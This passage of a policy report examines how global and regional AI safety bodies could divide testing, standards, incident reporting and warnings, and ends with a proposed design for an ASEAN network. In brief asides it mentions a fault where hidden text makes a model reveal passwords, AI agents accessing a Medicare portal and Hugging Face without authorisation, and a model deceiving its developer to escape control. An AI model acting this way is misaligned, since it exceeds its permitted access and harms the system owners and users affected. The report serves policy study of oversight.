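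For AI, the finding suggests that a regional body can be worth having even if it never tests a model. Small states could use it to learn about proposals early, agree on a position and send one well-prepared expert instead of none. Sharing this work would also help a ministry that has only one AI official. Europe's advantage may be smaller in AI than it was when Büthe and Mattli wrote, because the American national institute runs the secretariat of SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI.

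If a few firms control a region's joint position on standards, its smaller members may be worse off than if they had each taken their own. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the writing of Europe's AI standards. It wanted the European Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts involved. The Commission replied that its officials had told the group they had no documents showing those affiliations. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman asked the Commission for greater transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

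Taking a common position works better for negotiating a standard, which needs a single answer, than for testing, where a second tester is useful because it can reach a different result.

### Europe's standards for the AI Act

The AI Act sets legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure, and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. In June 2021, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write these standards. The European Commission formally requested them in May 2023, and its *General FAQ* lists the ten areas the request covers, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity.

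| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| By September 2024 | JTC 21 declines to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and the IEC |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates the request and extends the deadline to August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for the end of 2026 |
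| July 2026 | They approve the first standard, EN 18286, and the EU postpones the high-risk duties |
| October 2026 | EN 18286 gains its legal effect |

The committee prefers to use international texts, to limit divergence and save time, according to its published plan in ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). In 2023 it adopted ISO and IEC standards on AI terminology and machine-learning systems, a year after their international publication. But it declined to jointly develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness because, according to the newsletter, of the specificities of the European context.

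The Commission concluded that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, which had seemed a more promising candidate for adoption, did not match the quality management system required by the Act. This international standard, published in 2023, sets out how to set up a management system for AI, and independent auditors can certify that an organisation has done so. An organisation using it manages AI in line with its own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could run a well-organised management system and still accept a risk to job applicants that the law forbids.

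*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the guidelines of the international and European bodies prohibit standards from addressing legal compliance, so as to avoid barriers to trade. European regulators will therefore rarely find the answers they need in an international text that follows this principle. Europe's harmonised standards address this problem with an annex that links each clause to a legal requirement.

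JTC 21 therefore wrote its own quality management standard, EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert reports that it was adopted on 12 July 2026, more than 14 months after the original deadline for the whole set of standards. It also reports that the Commission then reviewed and cited EN 18286, which became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

The rest were still in development that month, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* shows that the cybersecurity draft reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, about eight months late, and lists publication for January 2027. The logging draft reached the same stage more than 15 months late, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists its publication for 30 May 2027. Both publication dates fall after the target that CEN and CENELEC set in their emergency measures.

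Those measures put a small group of experts in charge of finishing six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also let a draft skip the final vote if the enquiry is positive, and leave comments from the enquiry for the next edition. CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. The trade-off is reasonable if the next edition follows quickly, but companies may meanwhile build their products around errors that reviewers had already found.

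The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI when the standards were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment systems as reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The main high-risk duties moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

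The AI Act already contained something close to a takeover rule in Article 41, which lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver in time. Lawmakers postponed the duties instead. Using the power would have been difficult because the Commission would have needed many of the same experts to solve the same technical problems. A takeover rule helps little if the substitute depends on the same people as the body it replaces.

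None of these standards specifies what the developer of the model with the password fault must do. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It relies instead on a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry the presumption of conformity. A hospital system built on the model could still fall under the high-risk standards.

### How much of the delay came from having two levels

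Having both international and regional standards bodies probably accounts for less than half of the delay. By September 2024, 16 months after the Commission's request, JTC 21 had decided not to develop the risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO. The logging standard, which grew out of the trustworthiness project, is listed for publication four years after the request. Even if the committee had spent all 16 months deciding whether to work with ISO, that would explain only a third of the four years, and it certainly did other work in that time. This is a rough bound, because the experts kept attending international meetings and comparing texts after September 2024.

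The order in which the standards appeared also suggests that the international bodies did not cause most of the delay. The terminology standards, which came directly from ISO and the IEC, were ready early. The drafts on risk management and trustworthiness were still late after JTC 21 took sole charge of them.

AI itself is hard to standardise. Bisconti and Galisai point out that an AI model can give different answers to the same input, that its developer may update it often and that test methods are immature. A standard for a medical chatbot, for example, has to specify how much variation between answers is acceptable, and specialists do not yet agree on this. JTC 21 had already adopted one technical report on robustness, but noted in its plan that little further material was available because the question was still at the frontier of research. A single global committee would have faced the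 same difficulty.

The legal demands slowed the work further. The Commission requested the standards 14 months before the EU published the final Act, so the drafters began writing standards for a law that could still change. They then had to satisfy the Commission as well as each other. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. The Commission argues, plausibly, that early comments prevent later rejections, but answering those comments also takes time.

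No single body has written a comparable set of AI standards for the same law, so nobody can say exactly how much each of these causes, including the legal demands, contributed. Still, it seems safe to say that abolishing JTC 21 would not have produced suitable standards by April 2025, because ISO and the IEC had no text that met the Act's requirements and no duty to write one.

Separating the test method from the legal threshold would help AI safety bodies. Bisconti and Galisai recommend a similar division between general standards and those for particular sectors. A global body could define how to test whether hidden text makes a model reveal passwords, and how to report the success rate. Europe could then prohibit a model that fails in one test out of 1,000, while another region tolerates one in 100. Developers would run the test once, and each region would apply its own limit to the result.

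### The breakdown of Africa's internet registry

Standards bodies can be years late while the products they cover continue to work. The organisations that register internet addresses provide a daily service, so one of them is a better test of what happens when a regional body fails.

Every network on the internet needs numerical addresses that no other network uses. ICANN, the body that coordinates these addresses globally, gives large blocks of them to five regional registries, one each for Africa, the Asia-Pacific, Europe and the Middle East, Latin America and the Caribbean, and North America. Each registry distributes addresses to the networks in its region and keeps the public record of who holds them. The registries follow common global rules, but each is a separate organisation with its own members and board.

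Africa's registry, AFRINIC, is a company in Mauritius. Between 2013 and 2016 it gave about 6.2 million addresses to Cloud Innovation, a company registered in the Seychelles. Older internet addresses had become scarce and valuable. AFRINIC later accused Cloud Innovation of breaking its membership agreement, in part by using the addresses outside Africa. Cloud Innovation denied that the rules forbade this. When AFRINIC moved to take the addresses back in 2021, Cloud Innovation sued, and in July a Mauritian court froze the registry's bank accounts.

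More lawsuits followed, some blocking elections to AFRINIC's board. By late 2022 the registry had no chief executive and too few directors to make decisions. In September 2023 the Supreme Court of Mauritius appointed a receiver to preserve its assets and organise an election. The vote took place in June 2025, but the receiver annulled it after a dispute over a power of attorney. In September 2025 the members elected eight directors, about three years after the board stopped functioning.

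Africa's internet kept working during this time. Routers do not check the registry each time they send data, so networks could keep using the addresses they already held. AFRINIC's staff also maintained the public record and the related technical services. But with no board to govern it, the registry could not adopt the new address policies that its community had agreed on, and networks that needed addresses depended on an organisation that might not survive.

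The other four registries continued as normal. A judge in Mauritius could freeze AFRINIC's accounts but not those of the registry in Brisbane or Amsterdam. Dividing the work by region therefore made the system more resilient by limiting the damage, but it did nothing for the people who relied on AFRINIC.

### Why no other registry could take over

The other registries had the technical skill to serve Africa. Registries based in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific had served African networks between them before AFRINIC gained recognition in 2005. But they had since handed over that role, and there were no rules for taking it back.

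The global criteria from 2001 described how a region could obtain a registry but contained no procedure for removing one that had failed or appointing a temporary substitute. AFRINIC's contracts were with its own members, and after 2023 a court-appointed receiver controlled its assets. If another registry had started to register African addresses, the two organisations might have recorded different holders for the same address, and network operators would have had to choose which record to trust. Because each address needs a single recorded holder, an unauthorised backup could have done more harm than a weak registry.

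The registries asked for a revision of the criteria in 2023, while AFRINIC was in receivership. Drafts published in 2025 cover the whole life of a registry, including its removal. They would require registries to prepare for continuity and allow another operator to provide a failing registry's services temporarily. Consultation on the second draft closed in November 2025. The text binds no one until ICANN and the registries approve it, so AFRINIC's members had to get through the crisis without it.

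Even a good takeover rule might not have worked smoothly. A Mauritian court could have ordered AFRINIC to keep its records, whatever the global rules said. A substitute would have needed a recent copy of those records outside Mauritius, and contracts in which AFRINIC's members had already accepted a temporary operator. Someone would also have needed the authority to declare that the registry had failed, which is difficult when the technical services still work and only the management has collapsed.

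Overlap is less of a problem in AI testing than in address registration, because two bodies can safely test the same model but two registries cannot safely assign the same address. In other respects, it is harder for a substitute to take over AI testing. An address register is mostly a database that another registry can copy. An AI testing body also needs a developer's consent, staff with security clearance and sometimes computers inside a closed network, and a substitute does not automatically get any of these.

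Having one AI safety body per region therefore provides redundancy only if another body can do the work of one that fails. If the African body stopped working, the European and Asian bodies might have no access to its incident reports, no agreement with its governments and no right to issue warnings in its place.

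## How the channels between bodies change the outcome

If regional bodies regularly exchanged incident reports, one could more easily stand in for another that had failed. Warnings that reached every body at once would also protect hospitals sooner, but sharing verdicts that quickly can persuade other evaluators to stop investigating. Economists and network scientists have studied both effects in controlled experiments, where they can change only the communication channel. They can't do this with real institutions, so the experiments are the best place to start, even though most subjects were playing for only a few dollars.

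### Groups that depend on their least active member

Containing a fault that spreads from region to region is a weakest-link task. The game that van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) designed for *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* has the same structure. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes how it worked. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking, and after each round they learned only the lowest effort in the group. Each student earned:

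$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort)

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10.

All the students therefore wanted the same outcome, but they failed to reach it. Within ten rounds, 72% of them were choosing an effort of 1. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% chose 7 immediately and 96% did so by the fifth round, which shows that they understood the game. Once effort cost money again, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds.

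Pairs did much better. When two students kept the same partner, 90% reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. There was no clear trend when partners changed every round.

Size matters so much because each member of a larger group has to be more reliable. Suppose each student expects the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 then pays better than choosing 1 only if the chance that everybody else chooses 7 is above 50%. In a pair, the partner has to be more than 50% likely to choose 7. In a group of 15, each of the 14 others has to be slightly more than 95% likely to choose it, because 0.95¹⁴ is about 49%.

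Regional bodies would face a similar choice if they had to disconnect a popular model while a fault was spreading. Disconnecting it would disrupt a region's own hospitals, and would do no good if another region left the model running. An official who trusts nine of ten counterparts to disconnect it but doubts the tenth still has a reason to wait.

*When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) reports that other teams have reproduced the collapse in groups of 6 to 14, but concludes that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Groups did better when experimenters raised the reward for full effort, or spread the stakes over more rounds so that a failed attempt cost less. This supports holding frequent, low-stakes exercises between safety bodies. It is less reassuring about a real emergency, which may offer only one round.

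### What messages change

The simplest remedy is to let people say what they intend to do. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) tested this with pairs of players in *Communication in coordination games*. In one game, each player could take a safe 800 points or try for 1,000, but a player who tried alone got nothing. Trying therefore made sense only for someone at least 80% sure that the partner would try too.

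Messages in these experiments were free and not binding, yet they greatly changed the outcomes. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) gives the rates for this type of game and for one in which the two players prefer different joint plans but would both rather agree than not.

| Messages before the choice | Both reach the better but riskier outcome | Both settle on the same plan when each prefers a different one |
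|---|---|---|
| None | Almost 0% | 41% |
| One player sends | 53% | 95% |
| Both send | 90% | 55% |

The ranking of one-way and two-way messages reverses because the players face a different problem in each game. In the risky game, they need reassurance, and a player who only sends a message receives none. In the game where they want different plans, one of them has to give way, and two simultaneous announcements often repeat the disagreement. Several rounds of two-way messages raised agreement only to 63%.

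This suggests that AI safety bodies should use two-way confirmation before a joint shutdown, and a one-way announcement when they only need to know who will speak first, such as a lead rule agreed in advance.

A standing rule also has to look fair to the bodies that must follow it. In another experiment in Crawford's survey, a non-binding public suggestion of which option to choose raised coordination from 40% to 98% when the suggested outcome was efficient and symmetric. When the suggested outcome favoured one player, the rate was 16%. If a global body always named itself or the EU AI Office as lead, other regions might ignore its choice.

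In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling (2009) offer a theory of why the direction of messages matters. In their example, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt, and one who hunts alone gets 0. One who plays safe gets 8 if the partner hunts and 7 if the partner also plays safe. A hunter who thinks the partner will choose at random expects 4.5 from hunting and 7.5 from playing safe, and so announces safe play and does it. A message from the partner beforehand could have changed that estimate. The theory also predicts that messages can leave people worse off in some games where their interests partly conflict.

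Most emergencies would involve more than two bodies. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) studied the weakest-link game with larger groups. They ran 28 sessions of nine people each, 252 subjects in all, split between that game and one in which the median effort counted. In the sessions with messages, everyone announced a number before each of the eight rounds, and a screen showed how many people had announced each number.

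In the weakest-link game, most group members were choosing the highest effort by the end of six of the eight sessions with messages, but none of the four without. If messages made no difference, a gap this large would arise about 6% of the time. When the median effort counted instead of the lowest, seven of the eight sessions with messages succeeded, compared with two of the eight without.

Messages began to help only in later rounds of the weakest-link game, as people saw others do what they had announced. In the first round, about 80% of subjects chose the highest effort whether or not they could communicate. Messages did not help in two sessions, where some people announced the highest effort and then did less. Average earnings in the worse of those two were $3.90, lower than in any session without messages.

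Promises are a weak basis for containment even when most people keep them. In the first round, 86% of those who announced the highest effort followed through. If nine bodies each independently keep a promise with that probability, the chance that all nine keep it is about 26%.

Crawford also describes experiments by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which subjects made promises just as often, but the promises were far less credible, when the sender would profit from the partner's risk regardless of what the sender did. Containment has this feature because every region, even one that does not intend to disconnect a dangerous model, gains if its neighbours do. Bodies should therefore exchange evidence of what they have done, such as a list of the systems they have disconnected and when they disconnected each one.

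### The dispute over fast networks

In testing, by contrast, one body's success can make up for another's failure, and the danger is that evaluators agree too soon. *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) simulated problem-solvers who worked on a complex task and imitated whoever in their network was doing better. Networks that spread information quickly did better in the short run but worse in the long run, because everyone soon copied the same decent solution and few kept looking for a better one. In slower networks, separate groups explored different approaches for longer.

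In 2012, Mason and Watts found the opposite in an experiment with people instead of simulated agents. Their subjects were connected in eight kinds of network and searched for high-scoring solutions. The well-connected networks did better, even on the kind of problem that was supposed to favour poorly connected ones. Good solutions spread, and network structure also influenced how much people explored.

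Several later studies help explain the conflict. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* compares ten networks in simulation and obtains both results, depending on how members learn from each other. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) distinguishes copying a solution from working on one together, and simulates both in a fully connected group and in a line where each member knows only the neighbours on either side. The line does better when members mostly copy, while the fully connected group does better when they mostly collaborate and combine different skills. Groups in well-connected networks can get both benefits by collaborating first and copying later.

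A more realistic experiment supports the case for slower networks. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* reports that teams with inefficient networks outperformed those with efficient ones in every trial of a data science competition. Both their best solutions and their members' average solutions were better.

The distinction between copying and collaborating is useful for safety testing, although the studies do not settle which network is best. An institute is copying if it reads another institute's finding of "no serious danger found" and moves on to another model, and collaborating if it receives the other's test records and adds its own method.

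Copying probably does more harm in safety testing than in these experiments. The subjects saw a score, so they could tell whether a copied solution was good. An evaluator who accepts a false "safe" verdict gets no such feedback until someone is harmed.

At the 20% miss rate used earlier, 4% of dangers get past two bodies that test independently. If the second body instead adopts the first one's verdict in half of all cases and tests independently in the rest, 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12% get past both. The second body then provides half the benefit with the same number of staff.

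The kind of information the bodies share may matter as much as how quickly they share it. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave 16-person groups a complex problem to solve and varied how the members were connected. In densely clustered networks, people gathered more diverse information but came up with less diverse theories. This is a reason for the bodies to share facts about a fault widely and early, but hold back their explanations of it.

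Institutes could also reduce the drawbacks of contact by communicating only at intervals. According to research described in *collective cognition*, contact between problem-solvers raises the average quality of their solutions but lowers the quality of the best ones, because people explore less. Groups with intermittent contact kept the benefits of constant contact. Two institutes could work apart for a week, compare results for a day, and then separate again. The right interval for AI tests is unknown.

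Sharing warnings quickly has none of these drawbacks. A hospital that hears about the password fault needs to close it, not find a more original solution, so slowing the news has no benefit. It therefore makes sense for institutions to share warnings through a dense network while keeping their evaluations separate for a time.

### When international organisations pool resources or defer

Unlike international organisations, students who share a payoff table have no governments influencing them. Richard Clark, the political scientist who found that countries with a second lender got lighter IMF conditions, examines in *Pool or Duel?* (2021) when international organisations with similar tasks cooperate and when they compete. His evidence comes from international lenders, which are more likely to pool resources by financing work together when the states that dominate them are geopolitically aligned.

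Clark's finding is a correlation, and aligned states may also resemble each other in ways that make joint projects easier. China is the leading member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which does not include the United States. The United States is a founding member of the International Network, and China does not belong to it. If Clark's finding also applies to AI, these two organisations are among the least likely to share staff or laboratories, though using a common warning form would require much less cooperation.

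Tyler Pratt's *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes* (2018) examines deference, a less demanding form of coordination in which one organisation accepts another's authority over an issue, for instance by adopting its rules. Pratt collected more than 2,000 policy documents from organisations concerned with counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring, and recorded which organisations deferred to which. Those that deferred to each other were more likely to concentrate on separate parts of the problem, so deference helped to divide the work without a higher authority to assign it.

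Organisations with weaker members also tended to defer to those with stronger ones. This may do little harm in standard-setting, where a shared standard is useful even if a powerful body chose it. It is dangerous in testing, because an African laboratory that finds a fault when the EU AI Office does not may give way simply because its members are less powerful. Pratt's method relies on documents, which record only formal deference, so it would not detect an evaluator who softens a draft after a telephone call.

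### Joint tests by the AI safety institutes

The International Network's joint testing exercises already serve as a channel for evaluations. In November 2024, the institutes presented a pilot that used an open model from Meta. In 2025, they ran a larger exercise on two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Farsi. A later exercise that year tested AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

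These exercises are better evidence of how to build a common method than of how far institutes disagree. In the multilingual exercise, the institutes mostly handled languages spoken in their own countries, so if a model does worse in Kiswahili than in English, the cause could be the model, the translation or the people who graded the answers. To measure disagreement, several institutes would have to run the same test in the same language on the same version of a model, without seeing each other's results. Chemistry laboratories routinely check their work this way.

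Two institutes that run the same test on the same model can still get different results by chance. Suppose the model reveals a password in 10% of attempts, and each institute runs the test 100 times. One could easily find 7% and the other 13%, because the typical difference between two such samples is about 4 percentage points. With 1,000 attempts each, the typical difference falls to about 1.3 points, and a 6-point gap would need an explanation other than chance. If an institute publishes only "moderate risk", its partners can't tell a real disagreement from chance. They need the number of attempts and failures, the exact version of the model and the test settings.

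### Who must tell whom about an incident

The incidents of summer 2026 raised the more basic question of whether public bodies hear about a fault at all. In one case, a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June. OpenAI knew of it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's knowledge of it | 44 to 74 days |
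| From OpenAI's knowledge to the government's | 10 to 40 days |
| Total | 84 days |

The ranges reflect uncertainty about the day in August. A faster reporting rule could have shortened only the second stage. If OpenAI had told the Australian government within five days, the government would have heard 5 to 35 days sooner, but at least 44 days would still have passed before anyone at the company knew there was something to report. Shortening that period would have required better monitoring of what agents do.

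Existing duties fit such a case badly:

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its voluntary code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office | Without undue delay; the code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's frontier AI law of 2025 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
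| Australia's data breach scheme | The organisation that holds the personal data | The privacy regulator and the people affected | As soon as practicable, with up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach |

Under the European and Californian rules, reports go to authorities in Europe and California. The Australian scheme requires whoever holds the data to report, but they may not know that an AI agent has been inside the system. None of the three clearly requires an American developer to tell a foreign government that the developer's agent has entered one of that government's systems.

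California's law also covers only "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to escape control can qualify, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that only read records on a government portal would probably not qualify.

The July intrusion at Hugging Face involved a different kind of victim, a company that hosts AI models and data for users around the world. A developer that alerts such a company reaches the party best able to fix the vulnerability, but not the ministries and hospitals that download software from the platform. For a shared platform, a channel therefore needs to reach a public body as well as the victim, and that body needs a way to contact its counterparts elsewhere.

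A duty to notify the government of any affected country would close part of this gap, but a developer may not know which countries those are. A simpler rule would require one report to a designated body, which would have to pass it on to all the others within a fixed time. This resembles the 24-hour health rule, except that the deadline should start at the first credible evidence of unauthorised access.

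### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US-China channel for AI incidents, announced on 25 September 2026, would link the two governments with authority over most developers of advanced models. It could carry warnings that no regional body can send. For example, if an agent developed in California broke into a Chinese system, a quick warning might keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack.

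A telephone line alone would not be enough, because either side can refuse to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs, and Beijing declined. The Moscow-Washington hotline, set up in 1963, has a more useful routine. Its operators send test messages every hour so that they can find a broken link before a crisis.

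To count as a coordination channel, the US-China arrangement also needs agreed rules, including which incidents qualify and how quickly the other side must reply. An announcement does not set those rules. A successful exchange of test messages would be better evidence that the channel works than another joint statement.

Whether information leaves a bilateral channel also matters to everyone outside it. The US and Chinese governments could both know about a fault and might have reasons not to tell officials in Nairobi or Brussels. The channel can prevent a dangerous misunderstanding between its two members without giving a global or regional body anything to act on.

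### Matching the channel to the task

Warnings should travel by more than one route. Suppose each link between bodies works 90% of the time and links fail independently. A warning sent through a hub uses two links and arrives 81% of the time, compared with 90% for a direct link. If it is sent both ways, it arrives about 98% of the time, because it is lost only if both routes fail. A chain of offices is the worst choice for warnings, as the WHO's experience with Ebola showed, although it can suit sensitive material that an official must check at each step.

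Direct links between every pair of bodies become harder to maintain as the number of bodies grows, so most bodies will want a hub for routine reports and direct links for emergencies. The direct links don't need to carry much traffic, but staff should test them often enough to notice when an address stops working or a contact leaves.

Bodies should notify each other automatically when delay is harmful and the facts are simple. If an official has to decide whether each report is important enough to pass on, fear of embarrassing a company or an ally will influence the decision. But a body that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook the serious one, so automatic notice needs a threshold, such as confirmed unauthorised access or a fault that an evaluator has reproduced. Discretion is better for judgments about who was responsible, because a hasty accusation can do lasting damage.

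Recipients also need different kinds of information. A hospital needs to know which model to disconnect and how, while another evaluator needs the raw records. Each copy of those records could be stolen, so they should go to a smaller group than the warning.

| Task | Route | Notice | What to send | When to compare conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Hub | On a schedule | Data and sources | After each body has drafted its own |
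| Testing models | Direct links between evaluators | Automatic once a body reproduces a serious fault | Test records, settings and model version | After each has recorded its finding, or when a time limit expires |
| Setting standards | Hub | Automatic for drafts | Full text and results of trials | Throughout, because the bodies need one answer |
| Reporting incidents | Hub, with copies to regional bodies | Automatic above a threshold | Facts on a common form | Not needed before reporting |
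| Urgent warnings | Hub and direct links together | Automatic | Affected versions and protective steps | Not needed before warning |
| Containment | Lead body, with two-way confirmation | Automatic | Instructions, then evidence of action | Before a joint shutdown, with a time limit |
| Verifying commitments | Direct links between inspectorates | Automatic if a developer refuses access | Sealed records | After each has reached its own finding |

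An urgent warning about a model can still influence independent evaluations of it, because evaluators who receive the warning know that another institute considers the model dangerous. Bodies can reduce this influence by leaving severity ratings out of warnings and describing only the fault, the affected versions and the steps to take. An institute with enough staff could also assign the second test to people who have not read the warning. They would choose which dangers to look for themselves, and might find one that the first institute had missed.

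## A worked design for Southeast Asia, with rules for crises and tests

Southeast Asia is a good place to work out such channels in detail because its governments have agreed to create a regional AI safety body but do not seem to have decided what it would do in an emergency. The 11 members of ASEAN adopted a declaration on the ASEAN AI Safety Network on 26 October 2025. Nine months later, ASEAN's secretary-general said in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (Kao, 2026) that the network would be "formally established within this year".

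### What ASEAN has agreed so far

CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes the network as a voluntary, non-binding arrangement that supports two existing groups of ASEAN officials. It is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop safeguards. The declaration left ministers to define the network's operating rules and long-term funding, with Malaysia coordinating the work.

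Malaysia will also host the secretariat, as Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026) reports. Its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, described the network as a platform for cooperation on capacity-building, regulatory preparedness and safeguards. The network does not seem to have published a budget, staff list or test results, so its work so far has probably been mostly preparation.

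ASEAN ministers signed a stronger text, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, in Manila on 14 November 2026. The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* reports that the agreement is legally binding and sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI. It takes effect 180 days after signing, on 13 May 2027. Countries that are ready can start projects under it and let others join later.

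Kao describes the agreement as providing for cooperation on AI, which is much less than a right to test models. The agreement also protects source code, according to CNA's *ASEAN set to sign landmark regional digital economy framework agreement* (2026). Such clauses in other trade agreements usually stop governments from demanding a company's code as a condition of sale, often with exceptions for regulators. If ASEAN's clause has no suitable exception, a regional tester could find it harder to examine a model than the EU AI Office does.

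Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced the Japan-ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership three days after the signing. The partnership involves exchanging information and good practice, according to a Kyodo report relayed by 72news.ru (2026). According to ASEAN, Kao had suggested in January that Japan and ASEAN work on safe AI through the new network, but neither account of the November launch says whether the partnership will use the network.

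### Quicker agreement or one more forum

ASEAN's 11 governments should find it easier to agree than the UN's 193. If each government dealt directly with every other, ASEAN would need 55 links and the UN 18,528. But a small group can still be slow, as with ASEAN's digital economy agreement, which took 38 months from the start of negotiations to signing.

Language is the better argument for a regional body. The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN’s needs-driven AI development initiative* reports that many of the ASEAN digital ministers who met their Japanese counterpart in January wanted AI that reflects their own languages and relies less on foreign systems. At the same meeting, Japan and Cambodia agreed to cooperate on a model for Khmer. People who build such models could also find faults that an English-speaking laboratory would miss.

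ASEAN's practice of deciding by consensus is a serious drawback in an emergency. If each of the 11 governments had an independent 95% chance of approving a warning within a day, the chance that all of them would do so is only 57%. Binding orders look even less likely. On 15 November, ASEAN's leaders encouraged members to strengthen voluntary frameworks for AI under their own laws, as Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth* reports.

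Capacity is also uneven. Singapore is the only ASEAN country among the founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes. A regional body could spread Singapore's expertise across the region, or it could just be Singapore's laboratory under a regional name.

Another ASEAN forum could also add to the fragmentation. The day before Takaichi's announcement, Malaysia asked for closer cooperation with China on AI safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). On the same day, Thailand's prime minister said ASEAN countries needed an independent AI policy. If Japanese partners bring one test method and Chinese partners another, the network might run two sets of tests whose results nobody can compare.

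The network seems worth having for testing and warnings, provided that its staff can issue a warning without waiting for 11 governments to agree. Requiring consensus to adopt the rules is tolerable because that happens only once, in advance.

### Dividing the work with a global body

A global partner would have some support in the region. Singapore's foreign minister said at the UN in September that countries need common rules, testing standards and potentially a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Lee's *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026) reports that another Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, thought countries with different regulations could still agree on evaluation, incident reporting and communication.

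The design below, including its deadlines and thresholds, is the author's own proposal, and ASEAN has adopted none of it. The design assumes that states have created a global body with a laboratory and a 24-hour duty desk but no power over developers.

| Task | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Global body, with a regional chapter that the network drafts separately | One report can serve everybody, but local evidence may contradict it |
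| Testing models | Both | The global body concentrates on raw capability, the network on languages and local services |
| Setting standards | Global body, with a joint position from the region | Developers need one method and one severity scale |
| Reporting incidents | Both, on one form | Victims may know only a local contact, and a second copy of the file survives the loss of the first |
| Emergency response | Both issue warnings; national authorities handle containment | One sender is enough for a warning, but only governments and companies can switch systems off |
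| Verifying commitments | Global body, with regional help at local data centres | Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China |

Both bodies would adopt five rules:

1. Lead. The network leads while every confirmed case is in Southeast Asia. When another region confirms a case, the global body takes over the lead.
2. Takeover. If one body does not answer a notice within four hours, the other performs its tasks. It hands them back only when both duty officers confirm this in writing.
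3. Issuing a warning. The senior tester on duty at either body may issue a warning once two people have reproduced the fault separately. No government or developer has to approve it.
4. Cancelling a warning. Both bodies must retest the repaired version and agree to cancel. If one is out of action, a standby institute does the second retest. If the developer withholds its records, the warning stays until outside tests have found no failure for 30 days.
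5. Conflicting findings. The more cautious advice applies for 72 hours. Meanwhile the bodies exchange full records, and a third institute, chosen by lot, repeats the test. If they still disagree, they publish both findings side by side, and the warning stays for any version in which one of the three has reproduced the fault.

Which body leads depends on where the cases are, because both can check that quickly. Always naming the global body as lead would be simpler, but players in the coordination experiments mostly ignored suggestions that favoured one side.

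Cancelling a warning is deliberately harder than issuing one, because two bodies must agree that the repair is adequate. At the miss rates assumed earlier, one body alone would approve 20% of inadequate repairs, while two together would approve 4% to 11%. Requiring both approvals also means that hospitals will sometimes wait longer than necessary for a model that the developer has already repaired.

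### Keeping money and access from failing together

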